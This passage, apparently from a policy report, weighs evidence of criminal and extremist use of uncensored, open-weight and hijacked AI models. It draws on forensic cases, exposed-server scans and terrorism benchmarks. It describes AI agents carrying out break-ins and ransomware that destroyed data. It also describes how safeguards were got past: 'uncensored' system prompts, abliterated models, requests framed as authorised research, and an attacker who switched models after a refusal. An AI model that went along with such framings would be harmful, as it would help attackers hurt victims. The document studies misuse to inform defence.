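Nobody knows how many people use uncensored models for crime, and the published figures don't allow even a rough estimate of the share of use that is criminal. The 3.6% of models for offensive cybersecurity and the ten hacking services among 52 web applications are shares of products, not shares of use. A fraudster who wants help with scam messages doesn't need a model labelled for fraud, and one busy fraudster may generate more text than a thousand hobbyists. Most users are probably harmless, judging by how many of the models and applications are for entertainment or ordinary tasks. But a small share of a large number can still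 matter. To use invented figures, since nobody has real ones, if a million people used uncensored models and one in a thousand did so for crime, there would be 1,000 criminals among them.

### Servers open to the internet

Some self-hosted models can be detected over the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware, accepts requests only from the same machine by default, but owners can change a setting to open it to the whole internet. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports an earlier one-day scan for such exposed machines and describes the known cases of misuse as anecdotal.

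*Silent Brothers* is a much longer study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 175,108 different hosts (machines reachable at an internet address) in 130 countries. Far fewer were running at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced three-quarters of all observations. Some hosts may have been the same home computer under a new address, and some were probably decoys that security companies had set up to attract attackers.

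Meta's Llama models were the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the compressed formats the researchers saw stored each weight in four bits. Nearly half of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or call other software.

At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, had a standard "uncensored" system prompt, which instructs the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a lower bound because the researchers could read only the prompts that servers disclosed. Abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed, don't need such a prompt, so the share of hosts running them is unknown.

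*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters story carried by Aaj News, gives a second figure. The researchers could see system prompts for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm, such as hacking, fraud, harassment or, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. That is just under 2% of all the models observed, but the prompts of the other three-quarters were not examined. Of the figures on open-weight models in this area, this one comes closest to measuring use, though a prompt that could enable harm does not establish that anyone committed a crime.

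SentinelLABS is more worried about outsiders. An intruder who finds an open server can use it to write spam or phishing emails without paying and without a provider watching. This is a sensible inference from the fact that the servers are open, but *Silent Brothers* does not document an attack through any of them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who directs SentinelOne's research, went further in the Reuters story and called some of the use "obviously criminal".

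### Hijacking other people's models

In October 2026 the security company Symantec published direct evidence that criminals were trying to use other people's exposed AI models for cyberattacks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. That summer someone sent it the complete instructions for an AI agent, apparently believing that a real model would carry them out. The agent was to find new targets, break into them, steal data and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) also describes a tool designed to run a full cyberattack without human intervention.

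Using someone else's model this way is a form of what security researchers call LLMjacking. The attacker stays anonymous and needs no account that a provider could ban. The owner pays for the computing, so the attacker also avoids the cost of a machine good enough to run a model, which is one of the obstacles forum members complain about.

Symantec's evidence of intent is strong, but its evidence of results is weak. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so it is unknown whether the agent could have completed an attack, and the reports give no number of victims. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were attempts to find models, try stolen access keys or locate exposed configuration files. Some of the harmless-looking requests may well have come from researchers running scans like SentinelLABS's.

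The operators had included a jailbreak, so they evidently expected to find models that still refused harmful requests. They wanted free computing and anonymity from other people's servers, and an uncensored model would have been a bonus. They also targeted gateways that connect to a company's paid AI accounts. An attacker might reach a strong closed model through such a gateway, but the model's provider could still notice the misuse and cut off the account.

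Hijacked servers of the kind SentinelLABS found would be much less useful to someone with stolen frontier weights. At four bits per weight, a model with 14 billion weights takes up about 7 gigabytes, which a good home computer can handle, but one with a trillion weights would take up about 500 gigabytes, far more than a machine set up for small models is likely to have room for. The thief would have to rent or break into data-centre hardware instead, which would mean putting the stolen files on a machine that somebody else controls.

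## Forensic reports on attackers who used AI models

Symantec's decoy recorded what some attackers wanted a model to do, but it had no victims. Other investigators have recovered attackers' files from real attacks, including instructions to AI agents, chatbot conversations, and commands that ran on victims' machines. These files sometimes show which model the attacker used, usually a closed one.

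### Four groups that left their servers open

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported on four hacking groups that had used AI agents in attacks between May and August. All four had left the servers behind their agents open to the internet, so CrowdStrike's researchers could analyse their activity and see which models they used. Most were versions of Claude, and some were DeepSeek's open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises WIRED's account of the findings.

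One group worked in Spanish and English and attacked healthcare in Argentina. It compromised at least 15 organisations, and CrowdStrike has evidence that it stole login details and medical records from at least one of them. The group built a harness like those companies use to test their own defences, in which a "Supervisor" agent directed each attack and an "Executor" agent carried out the steps. It used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

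A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia and also targeted private companies in Brazil and the United States. The group used Claude to survey a target. A person then chose what to do, and Claude carried out the attack without further help. The group relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 but also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat.

The other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking, were less skilled and used simpler harnesses that anyone could find online. The Russian-speaking group seems to have been motivated by money. The Indonesian-speaking group was the least skilled of the four, but it still broke into several Indonesian government sites, a Bangladeshi government site, and some private organisations.

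CrowdStrike argues from the success of these two groups that the main barrier to scaling up AI-run break-ins is the token budget, not engineering (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). Tokens are the units of text by which providers charge. Two groups are little evidence for a general claim, and nobody knows how many similar groups tried simple harnesses and failed. But the two groups' break-ins do show that an attacker can succeed without an elaborate harness when the targets have weak defences.

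The targets had weak defences. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told WIRED that the groups used no new exploits. They used the speed of AI to find and attack many organisations with ordinary, fixable security problems. People did some of the early probing, then brought in agents to work at scale. In almost all cases the models were older versions, not the best available. Meyers compared this to legitimate businesses saving money by giving routine work to cheaper models.

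CrowdStrike provides good evidence of what the groups did and which models they used, but not of how much harm the models added. People were breaking into poorly protected hospitals and government sites long before they had AI agents. Without AI, the Spanish-and-English-speaking group might have compromised three of its 15 victims, or twelve, and there is no comparison group to base an estimate on.

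CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes another campaign that came to light the same month, in which an attacker stole data from financial institutions with the help of ARTEX, an AI security-testing tool. According to Bot Mutiny, the attacker spoke Chinese and had left folders open that contained records of Claude sessions.

### What attackers ask for

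Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has examined requests that attackers typed into AI coding tools. Tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep a record of the user's requests on the machine where they run, and some attackers had accidentally exposed these records online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers mostly used closed models, and that some appeared to be using accounts stolen from companies to avoid paying.

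Cisco Talos describes about ten cases in detail. The attackers wanted help writing malware, scaling up fraud and spam, and finding security flaws. Many described only the result they wanted and left the rest to the model. In one case, a Chinese-speaking operator gave an AI assistant goals and occasional hints over two long sessions, during which the assistant took more than 4,200 actions. It found a way to watch recordings from live-camera services without an account, but later tried and failed to take over a server.

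AI helped these attackers most by turning public knowledge into automated tools. A French-speaking operator, whom Cisco Talos rates as a beginner-to-intermediate programmer, used it to build a system that exploited a flaw called React2Shell, for which other people had already published sample attack code. The system collected data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on its target list, or about 0.6%. That success rate is low, but trying another machine takes almost no effort, and the collected files included passwords and source code.

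### Where the models failed

The same records contain many failures. One experienced spammer used AI as the main developer of a system for sending test messages to tens of millions of addresses. The digital signature that helps email providers trust a sender was broken for the whole recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the messages. The spammer noticed impossible statistics, such as 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, and told the AI to find the cause. Much of the work in these sessions went into repairing faults that the AI's earlier changes had introduced.

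A Portuguese-speaking operator had an AI tool try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Another person, who understood little about programming, got a model to write a tool for flooding websites with traffic and appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. But this person could not fix or extend the tool without the model, and the model's replies contained more and more objections as the tool's purpose became obvious.

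Cisco Talos concludes that the skill an attacker already has largely determines what AI adds. Beginners could produce something that technically worked but couldn't improve it, while experts built platforms that could run an intrusion unattended, from the first survey of a target to lasting access. One of these platforms, Hephaestus, helped its operators compromise several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Hughes and colleagues similarly found on the forums that beginners could not tell when AI-written code was wrong. The conclusion is less consistent with CrowdStrike's report on an Indonesian-speaking group whose members had little skill but still got into government sites. The two studies probably measured different kinds of success, since breaking into a neglected server takes less skill than building a criminal business that keeps working.

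Some of the records do not connect AI to the crime. A Turkish-speaking operator had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency at one time and constantly used AI on the same servers. But in the recovered conversations the operator used the AI for general maintenance, and Cisco Talos found nothing that directly tied it to the mining. A study that counted every criminal with an AI account as a case of AI-enabled crime would have included this operator.

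### One attacker who switched to an uncensored model

Safeguards stopped few of the attackers in either study, because most got the help they wanted by presenting the work as authorised or harmless. The exception most relevant to the effect of uncensored models was a Spanish-speaking attacker who wanted to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside Telegram and handle cryptocurrency. The first model refused. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The attacker's agent then copied at least one application's database, containing records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

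Here the same person gave much the same task to two models, so differences in skill or motive between attackers can't explain the result. But this is only one person, and they had presumably learned something from the failed attempt. Cisco Talos doesn't name the uncensored model or state where it ran. The attacker may have run it privately or rented access from a commercial service that hosts such models.

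### Two ransomware attacks by unidentified models

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented case of a language model running a complete ransomware operation. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), titled after Sysdig's name for the attacker, describes the attack. An AI agent got into a server that ran Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and searched it for passwords and access keys. It then used that server to attack its real target, a company's database server with old, publicly known weaknesses. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and whole databases, and left a ransom note.

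The agent was better at destroying data than at extorting money. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is one that Bitcoin's documentation uses as an example. It also belongs to a real wallet that has received money, so Sysdig can't tell whether the model reproduced it from its training data or the operator supplied it. If it came from the training data, the operator had no way to collect a ransom.

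Sysdig believes a model was at work for several reasons. The attacker sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short time, many with comments explaining why each step was worth taking. After one failed login, the attacker sent a correct 15-line fix within 31 seconds, too fast for a person to have diagnosed the fault and written the code. The agent also acted on ordinary sentences that someone had planted for it to find, which a fixed script would have ignored. This is strong evidence of an AI agent, but it does not identify the model, and Sysdig could not see how the operator had set it up.

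Sysdig's description of the attack as AI-driven from end to end was too strong. The company later clarified that a person had picked the victim, prepared the servers and supplied passwords from an earlier break-in, according to *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered* (McCann, 2026). Later in July, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) covered a second campaign, which used ransomware built to destroy AI model files. Whoever was behind it apparently saw other people's models as a way to extort money, whether or not they also wanted to use them.

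The evidence that the attacker used AI is weaker in an attack on British schools, which Marius Baciu of the security company Bitdefender described in November 2026. A criminal who worked with the ransomware brand 3AM broke into one group of schools and linked its network to those of other schools to reach them too. Baciu writes in *3AM Hits European Schools* that the attacker used almost only standard Windows tools and that nothing in the toolkit was new.

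Baciu's argument for AI involvement depends partly on timing. Nine times, the attacker sent a new version of a failed command 40 to 101 seconds later. Complete rewrites took no longer than small corrections, though a person would need more time for them. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu infers that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. Other signs included a call to the school's backup software that didn't match the manufacturer's manual, a typical mistake for a model writing from memory.

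But someone copying error messages into an ordinary chatbot and pasting back its answers could produce much the same delays, and Baciu acknowledges that this may be what happened. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used or whether the model ran locally or on a provider's servers. Neither this attack nor JADEPUFFER can count as evidence for or against criminal use of open-weight models.

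### PromptLock, a prototype that looked like a crime

In one well-known case, investigators identified a self-hosted open-weight model. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program contained prompts for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, and accessed the model through Ollama. Each time the program ran, the model wrote new scripts to search, copy and encrypt the victim's files.

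ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal and reported no victims. It said at the time that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, but many news reports treated it as a new criminal weapon. Within about a week, researchers at New York University said the program was theirs. They had written it for an academic study of whether a language model could run a ransomware attack, and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it.

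PromptLock showed that a small, freely available model could do much of the work of ransomware under test conditions as early as 2025, but it is not evidence of criminal intent or harm. It was easy to mistake for criminal malware because a file on VirusTotal does not show who wrote it or why. The same caution applies to any other malicious program found without a victim, particularly now that so many researchers build such programs to test what models can do.

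### Open weights on somebody else's servers

DeepSeek sells online access to its models and also publishes their weights, so an attacker who uses a DeepSeek model is not necessarily self-hosting. If a company hosted the model, it may have logs, though investigators may have trouble getting them, especially from another country.

Press accounts of the CrowdStrike cases identify DeepSeek models but do not establish how the groups accessed them. The name "DeepSeek Chat" is weak evidence of access through the hosted service, because DeepSeek has used that name for the service. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) also describes a China-linked group using DeepSeek with another commercial model for espionage.

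Cases in which criminals host the model themselves are the best guide to what might follow a theft, because a thief would also have to run the stolen weights somewhere. An attacker who sends requests to DeepSeek's own servers is in nearly the same position as one who uses Anthropic's, though the two companies may differ in how carefully they watch for misuse.

| Actor | Model | Access route | Damage | Certainty |
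|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-and-English-speaking group | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hosted service for Claude; unclear for DeepSeek | Break-ins at 15 or more Argentine health organisations; stolen medical records from at least one | High for models and break-ins |
| Chinese-speaking group | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6; DeepSeek Chat | Proxy service in China for Claude; unclear for DeepSeek | Break-ins at government targets in Brazil and Colombia | High for models and break-ins |
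| Russian-speaking group | Claude, DeepSeek or both | Unclear | Break-ins at several targets | High for break-ins, lower for each model's part |
| Indonesian-speaking group | Claude, DeepSeek or both | Unclear | Break-ins at Indonesian and Bangladeshi government sites and private organisations | High for break-ins, lower for each model's part |
| Attacker on South Korean finance | Claude, with the ARTEX tool | Hosted service | Stolen data | High for the theft |
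| French-speaking password thief | Undisclosed | Unclear | Data from 54 systems | High for AI's part in building the tools |
| Spanish-speaking attacker on Telegram applications | Unnamed uncensored model, after another model refused | Unclear | Copied records of more than 1,300 users | High for the switch, none for the model's identity |
| JADEPUFFER | Unidentified | Unknown | 1,342 encrypted records and deleted databases | High for an AI agent, with a person in charge |
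| 3AM affiliate | Unidentified | Unknown | Break-in at one group of British schools, with access to others | Moderate for AI use |
| New York University researchers (PromptLock) | gpt-oss-20b | Self-hosted | None | Certain |

The only case in the table that definitely involved self-hosting was not a crime. Investigators have been able to confirm little about self-hosting in the criminal cases, and any of those marked "unclear" or "unknown", even in part, could have involved a model on the attacker's own hardware. The table therefore doesn't show that criminals avoid self-hosting.

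### Why attackers pay for closed models

The attackers in these reports could have used free models that refuse less, but many chose Claude or ChatGPT. An article in Lawfare describes a hacker who used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 rather than less guarded open-weight models such as Kimi or Qwen. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker eventually got every request through. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* also describes a hacker who combined OpenAI and Anthropic models. This may be the same person, so it is safer not to count the two reports as separate cases.

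If refusals hinder attackers so little, avoiding them is a weak reason to accept a worse model. Criminal sellers seem to agree, since ThreatDown (2026), a security company's cybercrime report, also found them reselling access to mainstream models.

Quality is probably only part of the explanation. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If it was near the frontier then, and if AISI is right that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, free models of similar hacking ability should have appeared between March and June 2026. The group that attacked Argentine healthcare was active between May and August, so it could probably have found a free replacement for Opus 4.5 by the end of its campaign, if not at the start. Convenience may have mattered as much as quality. Claude Code is a harness that works as soon as someone installs it, the user needs no expensive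 hardware, and an attacker with a stolen account doesn't have to pay for it.

The attackers' use of older versions also has two possible explanations. Meyers attributes it to cost. If that is right, these attackers had no great need for a stronger model, because an old one was good enough against badly protected targets, and a stolen frontier model would at first add little to what they do. Alternatively, they may have wanted the newest models but found them harder to misuse. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its strongest models, which would fit the second explanation but would also fit if those models were too expensive or restricted to vetted customers. Stolen weights would matter much more if the second explanation is right, because a thief could remove the safeguards that had kept attackers from using the newest models.

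CrowdStrike's point about token budgets also applies to stolen weights. Someone who had them would not have to pay a provider, but would need data-centre hardware to run the model, and a lot of it for an attack with many agents. An attacker limited mainly by money would still be limited by it, paying for hardware instead of tokens. An attacker who already uses stolen accounts could even be worse off.

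### Who gets caught

Investigators could have found mostly closed models because users of closed models are easier to find. Cisco Talos studied records from tools that mainly connect to models in the cloud, so its collection can't measure how many attackers host their own models. Reports from providers are even more limited in this way. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) lists operations that Anthropic disrupted, including break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters and a workshop in which Chinese undergraduates developed exploits. Anthropic could find these only because the requests passed through its own systems.

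A small calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Let *s* be the true share of attackers who use closed models, and let *c* and *h* be the chances that investigators detect a user of closed models and a self-hoster. Among the attackers they detect, the share using closed models is

$$\frac{s \, c}{s \, c + (1 - s) \, h}$$

Suppose that half of all attackers use closed models and the other half host their own, and that investigators detect 20% of the first group but only 4% of the second. Closed models would then account for 83% of known cases. These detection rates are invented, but a difference of that size is plausible.

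This objection applies less to the CrowdStrike cases, because the researchers got their evidence from servers the groups had left open rather than from a provider's logs. A group running its own model would have exposed its harness and instructions by making the same mistake. Four groups are too few for an estimate, but Claude dominated among them even though finding groups this way does not obviously favour closed models.

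A single group's choice between models is even more informative, because it can't be explained by differences in how easily investigators detect different groups. The Chinese-speaking group had DeepSeek available but relied primarily on Claude, which it had to reach through a proxy service in China. So the preference for closed models is probably real among attackers of this kind. The Spanish-speaking attacker on Telegram applications made the opposite choice, but only after a refusal, which suggests that some criminals use an uncensored model as a fallback when a better one refuses.

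These studies don't cover attackers who avoid such mistakes. A criminal who worries about leaving traces has good reason both to secure a server and to avoid a provider that keeps logs, so the attackers missing from these studies are more likely than the others to host their own models. They may also be more capable, though careless attackers aren't always unskilled, since two of the four exposed groups that CrowdStrike described had built sophisticated harnesses.

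No reliable figure exists for how many attackers these reports miss. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 attackers using AI agents in 30 days, several times the number whose servers it later described in detail. CrowdStrike also found that attackers who use AI increased their operations by 89% in 2025, according to Security Boulevard. Both figures count only attackers whose use of AI somebody noticed, and the second would rise without any increase in crime if existing criminals took up AI or investigators became better at recognising it.

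## Reports on terrorist and extremist use

There is much less evidence of AI use by terrorists and other violent extremists than by hackers, and most of it concerns closed models. The few reports about uncensored models describe boasts, early experiments and propaganda, but no attacks.

### What extremists have done with uncensored models

The best-known report concerns a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS) on the messaging platform Rocket.Chat. *Extremist Content Online*, published by the nonprofit Counter Extremism Project, describes how a user there posted an alleged conversation in January 2026 with a service called Uncensored AI about how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. The user admitted that the plan called for an impossible amount of one explosive, but claimed that the paid version would explain how to make any explosive. The project's researchers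 asked the free version for such instructions and didn't get them, which leaves the claim about the paid version untested.

This was a boast, and the researchers did not link it to any plot. It is also weak evidence about self-hosting, because the user was apparently a customer of an online service whose operator could have kept records.

*Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) reports that other ISIS supporters on Rocket.Chat have discussed "dark" language models and asked for advice on using them. These conversations are evidence of interest and perhaps some experimenting. Neves, who works for Moonshot, an organisation that monitors online extremism, also found people in violent extremist Telegram channels advertising AI tools for harassment and extortion. As with the criminal chatbots, the advertisements do not establish that the tools work.

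Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) covers an early-stage attempt to build a language model that promotes Nazi ideology. The analyst Sarah Womer, who discovered the project, is concerned about indoctrination and recruitment. Samuel Hunter of NCITE has a related worry about abliterated models. He told Michigan Public that they can respond to a bomb plan with cheerful praise, and he fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. That is plausible, but Hunter was describing the models' behaviour rather than an actual case of radicalisation.

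### Attacks and plots involving ordinary chatbots

Most of the cases involving real violence concern well-known commercial products. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports a finding that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had consulted ChatGPT, and that a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at a Finnish school that May had allegedly prepared a manifesto and plan with a chatbot.

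*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the research institute International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) has a broader count of more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI helped with the operation. These cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, but the count doesn't show how many of those people would have died if the attackers had used a search engine instead.

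The most detailed evidence on an organised group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members described using AI to plan attacks, fix weapons and review missions afterwards. ADF Magazine reports that the groups had specialised units and internal training for this. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the models as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Only DeepSeek is clearly an open-weight model, and nothing indicates that the groups ran it themselves.

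These first-hand accounts of use in a real conflict are much stronger evidence than chat-room boasts. But former members may exaggerate or misremember, and their accounts can't show how many attacks would have failed without AI.

Terrorists may see little need for uncensored models if ordinary ones will help them. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its staff, posing as ordinary users, got four leading closed chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help plan a large bombing and an attack on the power grid (Meyer 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, calls the resulting plans viable, though nobody carried them out.

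### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tries to measure how readily models help terrorists. Its director, Adam Hadley, explained the method and the policy case the same month.

The pilot covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, ranging in size from 7 billion weights to the largest available. Researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests covering 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each request came in three versions, which stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be for research. Researchers asked one question at a time, in English, without jailbreaks, and did not try again after a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism therefore treats its results as a minimum.

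About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Some coverage misreports this as a third of the models. The researchers had software run equivalent searches, collected what a competent person might have found in a similar time, and graded the difference. The models fully refused in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they began by refusing but then supplied the content. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those presented as research, although the technical content was the same.

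Two of the 27 models were abliterated versions of open-weight models, made and posted for download by other people. These two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The unmodified open models were not consistently less safe than the closed ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, while two Mistral models ranked near the bottom with the abliterated pair.

The two abliterated models complied with nearly all requests, as expected, but it is less clear how useful their answers were. Hadley distinguishes between whether a model complies and whether its answers are useful, and a small abliterated model may answer every question but get the hard ones wrong.

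CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed a larger test in October. A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, however it handled hundreds of other requests. That strict standard makes sense if one answer could be disastrous, but the failure rate is not the share of requests that models answer.

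Hadley proposes that developers test for terrorist misuse as a separate category before release, and that anyone planning to publish a frontier model's weights first try to remove its safeguards and report the results. He doesn't want to ban open-weight models, but if the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks a restricted release, or none, may be appropriate. He knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough further training undoes any model's safeguards, every model would eventually fail the test, and the release decision would depend on how capable the model was. The test could still measure how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards.

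Hadley's other main proposal is that inference providers, companies that run models on their own hardware for customers, should check customers who run stripped models at scale. This would do nothing about a small model on someone's laptop, but the largest models need data-centre hardware that few extremists own. The same checks might catch someone running stolen weights on rented machines, if the provider could recognise the model.

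### Sensitive biology questions

Biological weapons are one of the few ways a small group might kill a very large number of people. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes a test of how the model handles sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026.

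The model answered the sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI tested no abliterated versions, so it calls the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

In CAISI's test, the American models ran with the extra filters their developers use in the public versions, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a user's own machine. That's a fair comparison for someone choosing between them today. But a thief who copied an American model's weights could run the model without those filters, so it would probably refuse less often than it did in the test.

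CAISI states that the biology test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy". Other AI models judged whether GLM-5.2 had complied, and the score for detail was the percentage of relevant keywords in each answer. A confident answer that used the right vocabulary could therefore score well even if it contained a fatal error.

To carry out an attack, a user who gets an accurate answer still has to recognise that it is right, obtain materials, do practical work that may go wrong in ways the model can't detect, and avoid arrest. A model could help with several of these steps, particularly by suggesting what to try after a failure, but neither CAISI's test nor the terrorism benchmark measures whether a novice with a model gets further than one without. Measuring that would require a controlled trial with people doing safe substitute tasks.

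### Why there is less evidence than for cybercrime

Far fewer people attempt terrorism than cybercrime, and each attempts it less often. A hacker can try thousands of machines in a day and learn from the failures, while someone planning a bombing may get one chance. Physical obstacles reduce the number of cases further. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) attributes the rarity of chemical, biological and radiological attacks largely to the difficulty of making and using the weapons. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in researching such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability.

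Security agencies also often withhold details of how suspects used AI, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Court cases make some chat logs public, but months or years later. Members of armed groups rarely talk to researchers, and Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade before these interviews, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). AI companies publish reports on misuse, but Neves finds that these focus on cybercriminals.

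The evidence on terrorism may be better in one respect than the evidence on cybercrime. Police who arrest a suspected attacker usually seize the person's computer and phone, where they could find a downloaded model. They often can't identify hackers or get access to their computers. The lack of reports of uncensored models in the best-known attacks is therefore slightly more informative than a lack of such reports in cybercrime, provided that police know what to look for and disclose what they find.

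### What a short quiet period can show

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, predicts how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack might occur. This implies none had occurred by then. But a few years without such an attack are weak evidence that the risk is small.

Suppose that uncensored models create a 5% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That would be a terrible risk, equivalent to an average of 500 deaths a year. Yet the chance of seeing no such attack in three years would be 0.95³, or about 86%. Someone who at first thought it equally likely that this risk was real and that there was no risk at all should, after three quiet years, still think it 46% likely to be real:

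$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.86}{0.5 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.46$$

If the annual chance of an attack were 5%, it would take 59 years without one before the probability of such a run fell below 5%. These figures are hypothetical, but a short period without attacks is weak evidence about any rare and severe event. It is stronger evidence against much higher estimates. If the annual chance were 50%, the probability of three years without an attack would be only 12.5%.

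The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same each year, which overstates how much we can infer from the lack of incidents. People had only weaker models during most of those years, so the record is an even poorer guide to what could happen with stronger ones.

### Too little motive or too little capability

Uncensored models may not have led to major attacks because few people want to commit them, and those who do have simpler methods. Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists favour whatever is cheap, reliable and at hand, such as knives and vehicles, and that AI has so far made some of their work more efficient without giving them new abilities. They cite the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who said that jihadists seemed not to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Juelich's interviews are strong evidence that Boko Haram, at least, has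 used it, though many groups could still have no operational need for it. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that it will make them more successful.

The other reading is that some extremists have long wanted to cause mass casualties but lacked the ability. Al-Qaeda's failed weapons research fits this reading, since the group had motive, money and years to work. A model could matter if such a group is held back by a lack of expert advice. According to an analysis published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), models can diagnose problems and guide an inexperienced person through a technical project, which a manual cannot do. Hadley adds that an abliterated model on private hardware is cheap, adaptable and hard to detect, which are the qualities sceptics say terrorists look for. This is true of small models,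 but the strongest open-weight ones are neither cheap nor simple to run.

Each reading seems to fit a different kind of attack. Almost anyone can carry out a stabbing or drive a vehicle into a crowd, so such attacks must be rare mostly because few people want to commit them, and a better model would change little. With biological and chemical weapons, at least one determined group tried and failed. A model might supply missing knowledge but not materials or practical skill, and the group's failure does not show which of these it lacked.

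## Tests of how close open-weight models come to the closed frontier

The difference in capability between open-weight models and a stolen one matters most when a crime requires a model above some threshold. Suppose that fraudsters want to infect people who merely visit a web page, and that this requires a model able to write a working attack on an up-to-date browser. If no open-weight model can do that, the absence of such attacks with open-weight models is no evidence that criminals would not carry them out with a stolen model that can.

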